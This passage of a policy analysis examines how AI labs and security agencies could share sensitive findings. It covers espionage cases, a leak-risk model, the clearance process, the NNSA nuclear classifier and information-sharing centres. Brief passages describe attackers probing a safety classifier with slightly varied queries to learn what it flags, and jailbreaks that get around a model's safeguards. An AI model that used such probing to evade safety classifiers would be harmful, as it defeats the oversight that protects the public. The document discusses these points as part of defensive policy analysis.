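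The CIA closely guarded the names of its Soviet sources, but Ames needed them for his job. He headed the Soviet branch of the CIA's counterintelligence group and was responsible for looking for signs that Soviet intelligence had compromised the agency's operations.

Poor monitoring was already a problem before agencies widened access. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until 2001 and handed over about 6,000 pages of documents and more than two dozen computer disks. In his last years as a spy, he searched the FBI's case system for his own name to see whether anyone suspected him. A 2003 review by the Justice Department's inspector general criticised the FBI for doing little to check how staff used the system.

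Compartments may still have limited the damage. After the CIA's Soviet sources began disappearing in 1985, the agency restricted access to new cases to a very small group, and the losses seemed to stop. But Ames moved to a post in Rome in 1986, so it is hard to tell how much the restrictions helped.

### Did wider access cause the leaks?

| | Source of access | What they took or revealed | Time before discovery | What failed |
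|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Counterintelligence job at the CIA | Soviet sources and more than 100 operations | Almost 9 years | Checks on a trusted officer |
| Hanssen | Counterintelligence job at the FBI | About 6,000 pages and more than two dozen disks | About 21 years, with breaks | Vetting and checks on computer use |
| Manning | Analyst on a network with 400,000 to 500,000 Defense Department users | About 740,000 documents | About 5 months | Access controls and detection of bulk copying |
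| Snowden | One of about 1,000 NSA system administrators | More than 1.5 million documents | About 11 months | Control of administrators |
| Teixeira | Computer support for an intelligence unit | More than 40 images, plus copied text | Over a year | Colleagues' reporting and supervision |

Wider access made Manning's leak larger. Manning, an Army analyst in Iraq, could copy 250,000 diplomatic cables from SIPRNet only because the State Department had put them there. The reforms are much harder to blame for the leaks by Snowden and Teixeira, who had access because they did technical work that any secret network requires.

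Agencies discovered the later leaks sooner, but this doesn't show that their security had improved. A leak is exposed when the documents appear in public, while spies try to hide what they take. A spy who has been copying files from the same networks may still be undiscovered.

The number of documents is also a poor measure of the harm. Ames's betrayal led to at least ten deaths. Takai and Ferguson told the Senate that WikiLeaks had endangered people who cooperated with the United States. But Robert Carr, the general who led the Pentagon's review of the leak, testified in 2013 that he had no specific example of anyone killed because the files had named them.

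Politicians drew different lessons from Manning's case. Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, said "need-to-share got us into trouble with WikiLeaks". Collins wanted to keep the sharing but restrict access by job and monitor it better. The Markle Task Force, a group of outside experts, also argued that WikiLeaks was no reason to share less counterterrorism information. Collins and the task force were defending reforms they had helped shape, but the details of the leaks mostly support them. Manning and Snowden could each search a huge store of documents and copy from it for months. An alarm for unusually large downloads would probably have caught both of them, and analysts could still have received the reports they needed.

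Such an alarm would have been much less useful against Teixeira, who shared far fewer documents, or Ames, who could do great harm with a list of names. Sending selected reports only to selected people limits the loss to what a disloyal recipient has received and leaves fewer suspects, though it doesn't prevent the betrayal.

An exchange between labs and security agencies would need far fewer readers than SIPRNet. A lab could send a finding to a few named officials and keep the full prompts and transcripts on its own systems, where a leaker at the agency couldn't copy them. Both sides would still need to control and monitor the administrators of the computers that held the information, even if they weren't approved readers.

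## How can the risk of a leak be weighed against the risk of a blind spot?

Each additional person who reads a secret might leak it, but might also have evidence the others are missing. A simple model shows how both probabilities change as the group grows. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for labs and security agencies.

Suppose that *n* people read a finding. Each has a chance *p* of leaking it and a chance *q* of holding the piece that reveals the danger. The chance that nobody leaks is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and the same reasoning applies to the missing piece, so:

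- chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
- chance of joining the evidence = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If V is the value of joining the evidence and L is the cost of a leak, the net value of sharing is:

V[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ] − L[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose each reader has a 0.05% chance of leaking (p = 0.0005) and a 3% chance of holding the missing piece of evidence (q = 0.03). With 20 readers, the chance of a leak is about 1%, and the chance that at least one reader has the missing piece is 46%. With 500 readers, the chance of a leak rises to about 22%, and the chance that someone has the missing piece is nearly 100%. Most of the benefit comes from the early readers, because a second person with the missing piece adds nothing, while the risk of a leak keeps growing almost in proportion to the size of the group.

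To find the best number of readers, consider adding one more person to a group of n. The newcomer helps only if they hold the piece and the first n did not, which has a chance of q(1 − q)ⁿ. They do harm only if they leak and nobody else has, which has a chance of p(1 − p)ⁿ. Adding them is worthwhile as long as:

Vq(1 − q)ⁿ > Lp(1 − p)ⁿ

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives:

n < ln(Vq / Lp) ÷ ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

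Here q is 60 times p, and the second logarithm is about 0.03. If L = V, the right-hand side is 136.7, so the best number of readers is 137. If L = 10V, it is 59.8, and the best number is 60. If L = 100V, the first logarithm is negative and even one reader is too many. Sharing is no longer worthwhile once the harm from a leak reaches 60 times the value of joining the evidence.

| Cost of a leak | Best number of readers | Chance of a leak | Chance of joining the evidence | Net value |
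|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = V | 137 | 6.6% | 98% | 0.92V |
| L = 10V | 60 | 3.0% | 84% | 0.54V |
| L = 50V | 7 | 0.3% | 19% | 0.02V |
| L = 100V | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact number of readers matters less than it appears from the table. When L = V, any group of 100 to 200 readers has a net value within 2% of the best. Large mistakes still matter, though. When L = 10V, telling 500 people is much worse than telling nobody.

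### How likely is a reader to leak?

One widely reported estimate of p comes from a study of conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a hidden cure for cancer would have come out by now. The study used three real scandals:

- PRISM, the NSA internet surveillance programme that Snowden exposed
- the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left black men with syphilis untreated
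- the FBI's use of unsound forensic science

For each case, Grimes took the number of people who might have known and the number of years before exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then. This gave a leak rate of about 4 in a million per person per year for PRISM and Tuskegee, and 245 in a million for the FBI case.

If the p in the model above covers one year, it is about twice the highest of these rates and 120 times the lowest. The choice of p matters most when a leak would be very harmful. If L = 100V, the model's optimal number of readers is zero at the original p, seven at the FBI rate and about 140 at the PRISM rate.

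Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that these rates are unreliable. All three secrets came out, and nobody can count the ones that didn't, so the sample may make leaks look too common. But Grimes also assumed that whole workforces knew the secret, including all 30,000 NSA staff, which makes leaks look too rare. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, the same formula would give a rate of about 0.0004, close to the p in the model. Hagen also notes that the Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, so their study was hardly a secret in the same sense.

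The equation for shrinking groups was also wrong. A reader's comment on the journal's website, nmrqip's *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016), noted that it let the chance that a secret had already been exposed fall over time, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the equation. The main results assumed groups of constant size, so the error did not affect them. Another commenter objected that nobody could derive a general rate from three cases when the rate in one was over 50 times the others. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used the corrected equation but kept the lowest of the three rates.

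The leak rate is probably not constant anyway. Dentith (2022) argues in *Suspicious conspiracy theories* that people's willingness to expose a secret depends on what they would gain or lose, and that this can change when a new government takes office. The three scandals also gave insiders a moral reason to speak out. An ordinary test result gives a lab's staff much less reason to do so, unless they think the company is hiding a danger.

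A leak rate based on publicly known cases could be far too low for espionage, the kind of leak that labs and agencies fear most, because spies hide what they take.

### Where the model fails

The model treats readers as randomly chosen, but a sender can choose people who are more likely to have the missing piece. In 2001, the *Cole* investigators were much more likely than most FBI agents to see why Mihdhar's visa mattered. If choosing carefully raises q to 0.2, ten readers have an 89% chance of joining the evidence and a 0.5% chance of leaking it. Both figures are better than those for 60 random readers. Sharing can then be worthwhile even if L = 100V, and the best number of readers is seven. But senders often can't tell who will need a piece of information, as the records of 14 million threat indicators showed.

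A reader must also recognise the missing piece. In 2009, analysts had the reports about Abdulmutallab but did not connect them. If wider circulation gives everyone too many reports to read carefully, q falls as n rises, and the model overstates the benefit of a large group.

Leaks are not independent either, because one disloyal reader can make a colleague or relative more likely to leak. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, 40% were recruited, and two in five of those were recruited by family or friends.

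A shared computer network links readers' risks even more closely, because a hacker who breaks into it can take the secret no matter how few people have opened it. If the chance of such a theft is 5% and L = 10V, the best number of readers rises only from 60 to 62, but the net value of sharing drops from 0.54V to 0.06V. Securing the network would then do far more good than removing a few names from the list.

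Another assumption of the model is that several readers might each have the missing piece. If instead exactly one of 500 cleared people has it, and the sender doesn't know which, a group of 60 readers has only a 12% chance of including that person. Each added reader is then as likely to help as the one before, so the best choice is to tell everyone or no one. Telling all 500 is worthwhile only if L is less than about 4.5V. If the sender can find out who has the missing piece, they need to tell only that person.

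The model covers the leak of one finding at a time, but one person may have access to every secret. A system administrator such as Snowden can take thousands at once, so the harm from such a leak is that of losing everything the administrator can open.

The risk of a leak also grows with time. If each of n readers has a chance p of leaking a secret in a year, the chance of a leak over t years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ. Sixty readers have a 3% chance of leaking a secret in one year and a 26% chance in ten. Using the lowest leak rate, Grimes calculated that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure, but only 125 could do so for a century. At the FBI rate, the five-year limit falls to about 42 people. The harm from a leak can also fall over time, so a secret that only needs to last a week can safely have many more readers than one that must last for decades.

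### Leaks from the labs

Spies may get a lab's findings from the lab itself, before any agency sees them. In October 2026, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room, according to Associated Press' *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). OpenAI fired the engineer. *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (Leavy, 2026) describes the device as a $14 Chinese-made circuit board plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The charge doesn't prove the engineer's guilt, and the board's origin doesn't show who wanted the recordings. But a device like this could record executives discussing a dangerous test result without anyone breaking into the computers that store it.

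Labs are taking the threat of state espionage seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices. Anthropic has recruited people from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff. It also told investors that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there.

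These defences may still be too weak. The research organisation RAND has a five-level scale for how well a lab protects its model weights. Security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), which draws partly on the Financial Times. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies, said that neither fully met level 3 and that stopping a country like China would take much stronger security. Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its security could not stop sophisticated insiders or state-backed hackers using advanced methods.

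The RAND levels concern model weights, which are very large files that few employees need to copy, whereas a test result can fit in an email. A company that can't keep a foreign state away from its weights would probably also struggle to protect its staff's messages about what the model can do.

Rosen thinks better security would require labs to isolate their systems from outside networks and restrict what employees can see, which could slow their work. Competing labs therefore have a reason to delay these measures. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of governing lab security, using case studies of seven American compliance schemes and expert interviews. They expected government-enforced standards to achieve the most security but burden companies most, and self-regulation to achieve the least security. These ratings are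 judgements based largely on other industries, but the assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic are consistent with them.

Weak security at a lab gives the lab more reason to share its findings with an agency, but gives the agency less reason to share its secrets with the lab. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a foreign service will steal a finding from the lab whatever happens. Telling an agency can then cause a new leak only in the other 80% of cases, and the agency gets a chance to prepare for the theft. An agency that sends its own secret to the same lab, however, exposes it to a new risk. This makes it harder to give labs the classified threat assessments that Rosen says would help them improve their security.

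### Applying the model to four kinds of information

The harm from a leak depends on what the information would let someone do. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper distinguishes several kinds. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, while an *idea hazard* comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to powerful information that people could already have found. An *enemy hazard* comes from information that makes an adversary stronger.

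Bostrom does not weigh these harms against the benefits of sharing. The table below does so using the model, with p still at 0.0005. The values for L and q are guesses, chosen to show how the answer changes with the type of information.

| Information | Assumed cost of a leak | Assumed q | Best number of readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline evaluation result | L = V | 0.03 | 137 |
| Incident report before the lab has fixed the flaw | L = 10V | 0.1 | 29 |
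| Attacker's identity | L = 50V | 0.1 | 14 |
| Detailed method behind the evaluation | L = 100V | 0.2 | 7 |

A *headline evaluation result* might be that a model can help a novice with one step of making a pathogen. This result creates an idea hazard and an attention hazard, but a reader would still have to work out how to get the help. Many officials could use the result, and it is hard to know in advance which of them has evidence of someone attempting that step. Hiding the result clumsily could also backfire, because an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable, as Bostrom notes. A leak would do more harm when the headline is the first sign that something is possible, as with the encryption findings.

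The *detailed method*, meaning the prompts and transcripts, is a data hazard. Most people who need the headline don't need these details. A few specialists could judge whether the AI's advice would work in a real weapons programme, so the table gives them a high q. If the candidates were random officials with a q of 0.03, the best number to tell under the model would be zero.

If fixing the flaw described in an *incident report* reduces the loss from a leak, L, to V, the best number of readers rises from 29 to 51. But the lab and the public may disagree about L. Bostrom lists embarrassment as a separate hazard, and a company will count its embarrassment and legal bills as losses even when outsiders would benefit from the news. If these raise the lab's estimate of L to 100V, the lab will want to tell seven people when 29 would be best for everyone else.

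An *attacker's identity* is an enemy hazard. If it leaks, the agency may lose a source that would have produced many later warnings, so L can be high even if this warning is modest.

The risk of a leak may also be unusually high, because the attacker could already have someone inside the lab. If p is ten times higher, at 0.005, the best number of readers falls from 14 to zero. The agency could reduce L by using a tear line to leave out the country's name. People who vet the lab's staff may need to know the name, but an engineer can block a hostile account without it.

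## Who at a lab needs a security clearance, and how can findings reach people without one?

A lab can tell a security agency what its model can do even if nobody at the lab has a clearance. The US government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a company's own test results usually start out unclassified. The main exception is nuclear weapons data, which US law treats as secret no matter who produces it. Lab staff need clearances mainly when an agency wants to share classified information with them.

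### How an American company gets a clearance

A lab can't apply for its own clearance. The federal regulation *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR) requires a government agency or an already cleared company to sponsor it. The lab must also need classified information for a legitimate government purpose. Wanting to know who is trying to steal its models would not be enough unless an agency also wanted the lab to know. Some labs may qualify through government work. The AI Now Institute, a research group, describes Pentagon contracts under which AI companies would forecast the risks of future models.

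Under a rule reprinted by FindLaw, the Department of Homeland Security also has authority to clear people in certain private critical infrastructure sectors to receive classified information about cyber threats. This might help a lab worried about hackers, but it wouldn't help one that needed to know about a foreign weapons programme.

The company must then get clearances for some of its managers, including its senior management official and two US citizens who handle security and insider threats. The senior official can stay outside the process only temporarily, while the government considers that person's application. Cooley GO's *Facility security clearance basics*, a law firm's guide, explains that essential managers must be cleared at or above the level of the company's clearance before the company can receive it.

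Companies also have to declare their foreign interests. If foreign investors have too much influence over a company, it can't get a clearance until the government accepts a plan to limit that influence. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of this work, and its programme on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) is by far the largest, according to White & Case's *FOCI Update*. Foreign funds have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so both would face this question, although a small shareholding doesn't necessarily give an investor control.

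A lab with significant foreign ownership may wait longest for the classified information it would most want. The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the classification system, notes that access to nuclear data and compartmented intelligence can require the consent of the agency that controls that information.

A cleared company still needs separate approval to keep classified material on its premises. Without it, cleared staff have to read papers at an agency's office. A government-approved safe is enough for many classified papers, but compartmented intelligence needs a room with alarms, controlled entry, soundproofing and a ban on phones. A recording device would be much harder to hide there than in the executive conference room where OpenAI found one. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), some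 of the company's staff had raised concerns about its security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

### How long it takes and what it costs

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site, reports average waiting times that DCSA gave an industry committee in 2026. These are for company employees applying for their first clearance. The prices below are what DCSA (2025) charges Defense Department agencies from October 2026 for the standard investigation and decision.

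| | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |
| Price | $735 | $6,240 |

If an Anthropic engineer had applied for a Top Secret clearance the day Fable 5 launched, the average wait would have lasted until February 2027, but the government imposed and lifted its controls on the model within three weeks of the launch.

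The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives shorter government-wide times of 85 days for Secret clearances and 148 for Top Secret. But these figures leave out the slowest 10% of cases and are still about twice the targets of 40 and 75 days. Congress's auditor, the GAO, found significant reliability problems in the government's clearance data (*Personnel Security Clearances*, 2025), so even the official averages are uncertain.

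The government often reduces the effect of these delays by letting people start work before their vetting is complete. About 80% do so, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). This helps an agency that is hiring, but a lab's engineers already have jobs and need permission to read the classified information.

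A cleared lab could move faster by hiring people who already have clearances. Within the Department of War, accepting someone's existing vetting takes about two days. Labs are already recruiting people with intelligence experience. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. People with this background can probably judge a warning about a foreign intelligence service better than most engineers can, but they are less likely to know how to repair a model's safeguards.

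The wait for the company's own clearance is harder to estimate. *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*, a guide on a job site, says that no average has been published. DCSA (2026) aims to vet 90% of companies, including their foreign ownership, within 14 days of receiving a complete application. The system for doing this is still being built, and the target excludes the time needed to find a sponsor and prepare the application. The lab also has to pay for its own security staff and secure rooms.

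Britain has three main levels of national security vetting. A Counter-Terrorist Check is for people who work near likely targets or sensitive sites, a Security Check allows regular access to Secret material, and Developed Vetting allows regular access to Top Secret material. People need a sponsor, as in the United States. British rules put more weight on residence, typically requiring five years in the country for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting. A foreign researcher at a London lab may therefore qualify for a Security Check, although particular jobs can require British citizenship.

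### Why clearances suit labs badly

Only US citizens, including naturalized ones, can get an American security clearance, which excludes many of the people who build frontier models. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* describes a limited permit that lets a non-citizen see information up to Secret for a single project. The company must first get an export licence or a written decision that the government may disclose the information. The permit does not cover intelligence or nuclear weapons data, so it would rarely help with the warnings that labs need most.

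Clearing the right people may not be enough either, because they can't freely tell their colleagues what they learn. The eCFR defines an authorised person as someone with a favourable clearance decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Suppose a cleared engineer learns that a foreign service has found a way around a safeguard, but the colleague who maintains it has no clearance. The engineer can't describe the attack to that colleague, and even an urgent request to change one particular filter might reveal too much. The CIA analyst who kept quiet about Mihdhar's visa in June 2001 believed he faced a similar restriction, although the FBI agents in the room had clearances.

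Researchers who want to publish may also hesitate to accept a clearance. People who see compartmented intelligence sign a lifelong agreement to submit any writing that might contain it for government review. The agreement gives the government up to 30 working days to respond. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a similar duty for a former CIA officer and let the government take his book's profits, even though the government did not claim the book contained secrets. An AI researcher who later had an idea close to something in a classified briefing might struggle to show where the idea came from.

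The lab would also depend on the agencies whose conduct it might need to question. The government can revoke a company's clearance if the company fails to protect secrets or follow the security rules. It can also end the clearance when the company no longer needs access, and the company must then return or dispose of its classified material. Under NSPM-11, agencies may have to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against government policy. Losing those contracts could end the lab's need for a clearance just when the lab and the government most needed to talk.

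### Attempts to speed up clearances

In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic asked the government to "expedite security clearances for industry professionals". It also wanted labs to work with American intelligence agencies and their closest allies to monitor what adversaries could do. The submission included no deadline for clearances and no order of priority among employees. A faster process would help American citizens, but the rule that excludes foreign citizens would still apply.

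NSPM-11 made a vaguer offer in June 2026, listing help with "personnel vetting" among the possible benefits of the White House's partnerships with AI companies. An agency could provide this help by checking a lab's job applicants against intelligence records, without clearing anyone. The deadline for developing the partnerships passed in early October, and it is unclear whether they have led to clearances for any lab staff. The memorandum also required officials to start building a reserve of AI experts from outside government. If lab employees join, the government might sponsor their clearances for that work, but they still couldn't share what they learned with uncleared colleagues.

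The NSA has proposed requiring clearances for AI-backed cryptography research that company staff can now do without them. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA has shared the proposed rules with AI companies, and cites Reuters' observation that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. Under such a rule, a lab could have to take its best mathematician off a project because of that person's citizenship, even if the project concerned the lab's own discovery.

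### How Anthropic tested for nuclear secrets

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons belongs to a category called Restricted Data. This information is secret from its creation unless the government declassifies it, even if a private citizen works it out from published physics. Most other government secrets become secret when an official classifies them.

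The courts have never fully settled how far this rule reaches. In 1979, the government won an order stopping *The Progressive* magazine from printing an uncleared journalist's article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the question.

A language model could plausibly assemble Restricted Data in the same way. A lab that tested its model thoroughly for such answers might end up with nuclear secrets in its logs. Its staff might not recognise them, because judging whether an answer is correct can require classified knowledge.

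The NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, got around this by testing the model in a government-approved environment. From April 2024, its experts tried to get Claude 3 Sonnet to give dangerous nuclear information, and they later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The testers could compare the model's answers with what they knew without bringing that knowledge into Anthropic's offices. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

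Anthropic received the NNSA's list of warning signs and some example prompts in a form it could use. It built a classifier from the list and, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, used the examples to generate more than 300 invented prompts to run the classifier on. The NNSA checked whether each prompt had been labelled correctly, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. The agency could correct a label without explaining the weapons science behind it, so its secret knowledge shaped the classifier's decisions even though Anthropic never had that knowledge.

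Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) dates the classifier's announcement to August 21, 2025, about 16 months after testing began. Anthropic reported that the classifier labelled 96.2% of prompts correctly. Its only errors were the 5.2% of dangerous prompts it missed. The overall error rate of 3.8% therefore implies that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were dangerous.

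That leaves few harmless prompts for estimating the false alarm rate. If Anthropic used 300 prompts, about 80 were harmless. A classifier that flagged 3.6% of harmless prompts would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 80.

Because few people ask how to build nuclear weapons, even a classifier with a very low false-alarm rate can flag more harmless conversations than dangerous ones. If 100 in every million conversations were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, it would catch about 95 dangerous conversations and flag about 1,000 harmless ones. The second tool, which cleared the conversations about the Middle East, reduces this problem by reviewing several flagged conversations together.

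Anthropic first used the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic, where it caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but the testers were deliberately writing suspicious prompts, whereas a careful weapons scientist would try to look harmless. Anthropic also said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other labs could build similar tools with the NNSA.

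Anthropic still depends on the agency under this arrangement, because it may not know which signs to add if weapons scientists change their methods. An attacker could also send the classifier many slightly different questions and see which ones it flags to learn what the NNSA considers sensitive. A lab can make this harder by not telling users which rule they triggered.

### Five ways to organise access

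The best arrangement depends on what the lab needs to do with the information. The speeds below are rough judgements, except for the clearance times given above.

| Arrangement | Who can act | How fast | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few cleared executives | People who can delay a release or fund a defence | Months to set up, then hours | The warnings they receive |
| A cleared team inside the lab | Engineers and security staff on the team | Months to set up, then hours | All the secrets the team can open |
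| One-time briefings | The people briefed, within the limits the agency sets | Potentially days | The secret in that briefing |
| Government testers at the lab | Testers can find a danger; the lab must fix it | Months to set up, then days or weeks per test | The lab's models and trade secrets, plus any secrets the testers bring |
| Tear-line reports | Anyone at the lab who needs the report | Hours to months, depending on how long the agency takes to write it | The advice or warning signs, and perhaps clues to the source |

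*Cleared executives* are most useful for decisions that only they can make. When the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its models in June 2026, a cleared executive might have learned the reason that evening, if it was classified. But an executive couldn't necessarily judge whether the jailbreak was serious, and couldn't show classified evidence to the researchers qualified to judge it. The lab might then have to halt a product because of a claim that almost nobody there had checked.

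A *cleared team* can do that checking. It should include someone who understands the model's safeguards, someone who can search user accounts and someone who protects the lab's own systems. It also needs a procedure for asking uncleared colleagues to make changes without telling them the full reason. For example, managers could agree in advance to block an account for 48 hours at the team's request, while the agency prepares a version of the evidence that more people can read. The team's main weakness is that it keeps many secrets in one place, so a spy on the team or an administrator of its computers could steal more than they would learn from a single briefing.

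*One-time briefings* can reach people whom the government would not normally clear. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, lets an agency head disclose classified information to them in an emergency, when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the country. That could cover an engineer who has to stop an attack in progress. It is poorly suited to routine work, because the engineer may have no authorised way to ask follow-up questions or learn that the intelligence has changed.

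*Government testers* already have clearances and don't work for the company. Their independence partly answers an objection from Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief scientist, who argues that labs have a conflict of interest when they report on their own risks. But testers can't type classified questions into a lab's ordinary computers, so they need an approved system at the lab or have to take the model elsewhere, as the NNSA did. When they find a problem, they have to describe it in a form that uncleared engineers can use.

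*Tear-line reports* can reach the most people, including foreign citizens if the agency permits it, but they are useful only if the lab can act on them. In the earlier example of an informant in a foreign weapons programme, a report that chemists are asking commercial models about certain reactions might apply to thousands of innocent users. A report about accounts opened since March through a particular reseller would be much easier to act on. The agency should also state how confident it is, since the lab can't inspect the source.

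The extra detail makes the source easier to identify. If only three people in the weapons programme know which reseller it uses, naming the reseller could expose the informant even if the report names no one. To protect the informant, the agency could look for the same detail in another source, or add the reseller to a longer list of suspicious ones. The lab could then search its records and tell the agency how many accounts matched, which might help the agency judge whether its informant was right.

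## Which arrangements between firms and agencies have worked?

Companies and security agencies shared sensitive information long before frontier labs existed. Small groups of vetted people working on a particular case have had the best results, while large automated feeds and general-purpose centres have done worse. There are many audits, but few measure success. Auditors mostly count members, messages and clearances because it is hard to count the attacks that warnings prevented.

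### Centres run by their members

In 1998, President Clinton encouraged the industries that run critical infrastructure to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), through which companies in one industry warn each other about attacks. Visner (2026), who chairs the board of the space industry's centre, told Congress that members lead these centres and provide most of their funding.

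The financial industry's information-sharing centre, FS-ISAC, is the usual example of success. It dates from 1999 and has thousands of members, who can send it warnings anonymously. Banks have good reasons to take part because criminals try the same fraud on one bank after another, and a bank gains little when hackers rob a rival. From 2012, attackers whom American prosecutors later linked to the Iranian government repeatedly flooded US banks' websites with traffic. The attacks moved from bank to bank, so the first victims could use the centre to tell the others what to block.

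The government also prepares unclassified intelligence for banks. Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines findings from seven inspectors general, describes a Treasury office that gathers intelligence on threats to finance, has the department's intelligence staff verify it, rewrites it at an unclassified level and sends it to the industry. In May 2024, the Treasury added an automated feed for financial institutions. The department granted no clearances for sharing cyber threat information with companies in 2023 or 2024, and gave them no classified indicators.

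The Treasury told the inspectors that cyber threat information from other agencies was typically classified, which made it much less useful, and that once declassified it often arrived without any context. An office that knows the industry can restore some of that context.

Even in finance, the largest firms wanted to discuss some subjects in a smaller group than FS-ISAC, the industry's information-sharing body. In 2016, eight of the biggest American banks set up a separate centre to study threats to the financial system as a whole and work more closely with the government. The public evidence that FS-ISAC works is mostly its reputation and its members' willingness to keep paying for it.

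### The AI centre proposed in 2025

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC to share information on AI security threats across critical infrastructure. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House cyber office were to establish it. The think tank CNAS (2026) describes the planned centre as government-led, which would make it different from the ISAC that has worked for banks.

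Seven months later, a senior CISA official said the centre was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no date for its completion, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing centre, had already argued against building a new one. IT-ISAC stood to lose work to a new centre, but its argument was reasonable because a company's security team can follow only so many channels.

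By October 2026, the White House had given its new Super Intelligence Force the job of coordinating with AI firms and infrastructure operators. Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible role in the project. The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing the labs have to a member-run centre, but governments are not party to its information-sharing agreement.

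### The automated feed

Since 2016, the Department of Homeland Security has run Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that passes indicators of compromise between computers in close to real time. Companies, federal agencies, local governments and foreign partners can all join. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives its size for each year:

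| | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 188 | 304 | 135 | 88 | 105 |
| Indicators and defensive measures shared | 1.7 million | 12.0 million | 0.8 million | 1.1 million | 10.3 million |

A September 2024 report by the department's inspector general examined the first collapse. The Record reports that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping the participants who supplied data. However, volume fell 93% because one federal agency, which had been supplying about nine million indicators, stopped over security concerns.

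The recovery in 2024 was just as lopsided, with most of the indicators coming from one cybersecurity platform. It joined in March and added more than four million indicators to each of the feed's two main collections, one for federal agencies and one open to all participants. Without them, the year's total would have been under 2.3 million. The same indicators may have gone into both collections, in which case the year's total counts many of them twice.

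In an earlier review, DHS OIG (2022) found that participation grew in 2019 and 2020 but the quality of the information improved little. The Commerce Department told the inspectors that many indicators lacked the context needed to tell whether they were still relevant. The Treasury's security centre said information from CISA arrived weeks or months after the attackers had been active. Tostes and colleagues found that indicators can turn up in a company's systems months after their creation, so some late ones would still have helped, but recipients need context to know which ones to keep.

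The feed cost about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 per participant in 2024. Users whom the inspector general interviewed called it useful, but only ten of the 135 participants who were asked for their views gave them, and none of the ten was a federal agency.

CISA also tried sharing classified indicators, but it shut down both of its systems for this in December 2023 after concluding that any assumed successes did not justify the cost of technology and staff. In 2024 it still had 1,991 active clearances for people in the private sector, including 396 granted that year. Those people may have attended classified briefings, but CISA shared no classified indicators with them. A lab could likewise obtain clearances for its staff and then find that the agency had little to send them.

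### Joint teams

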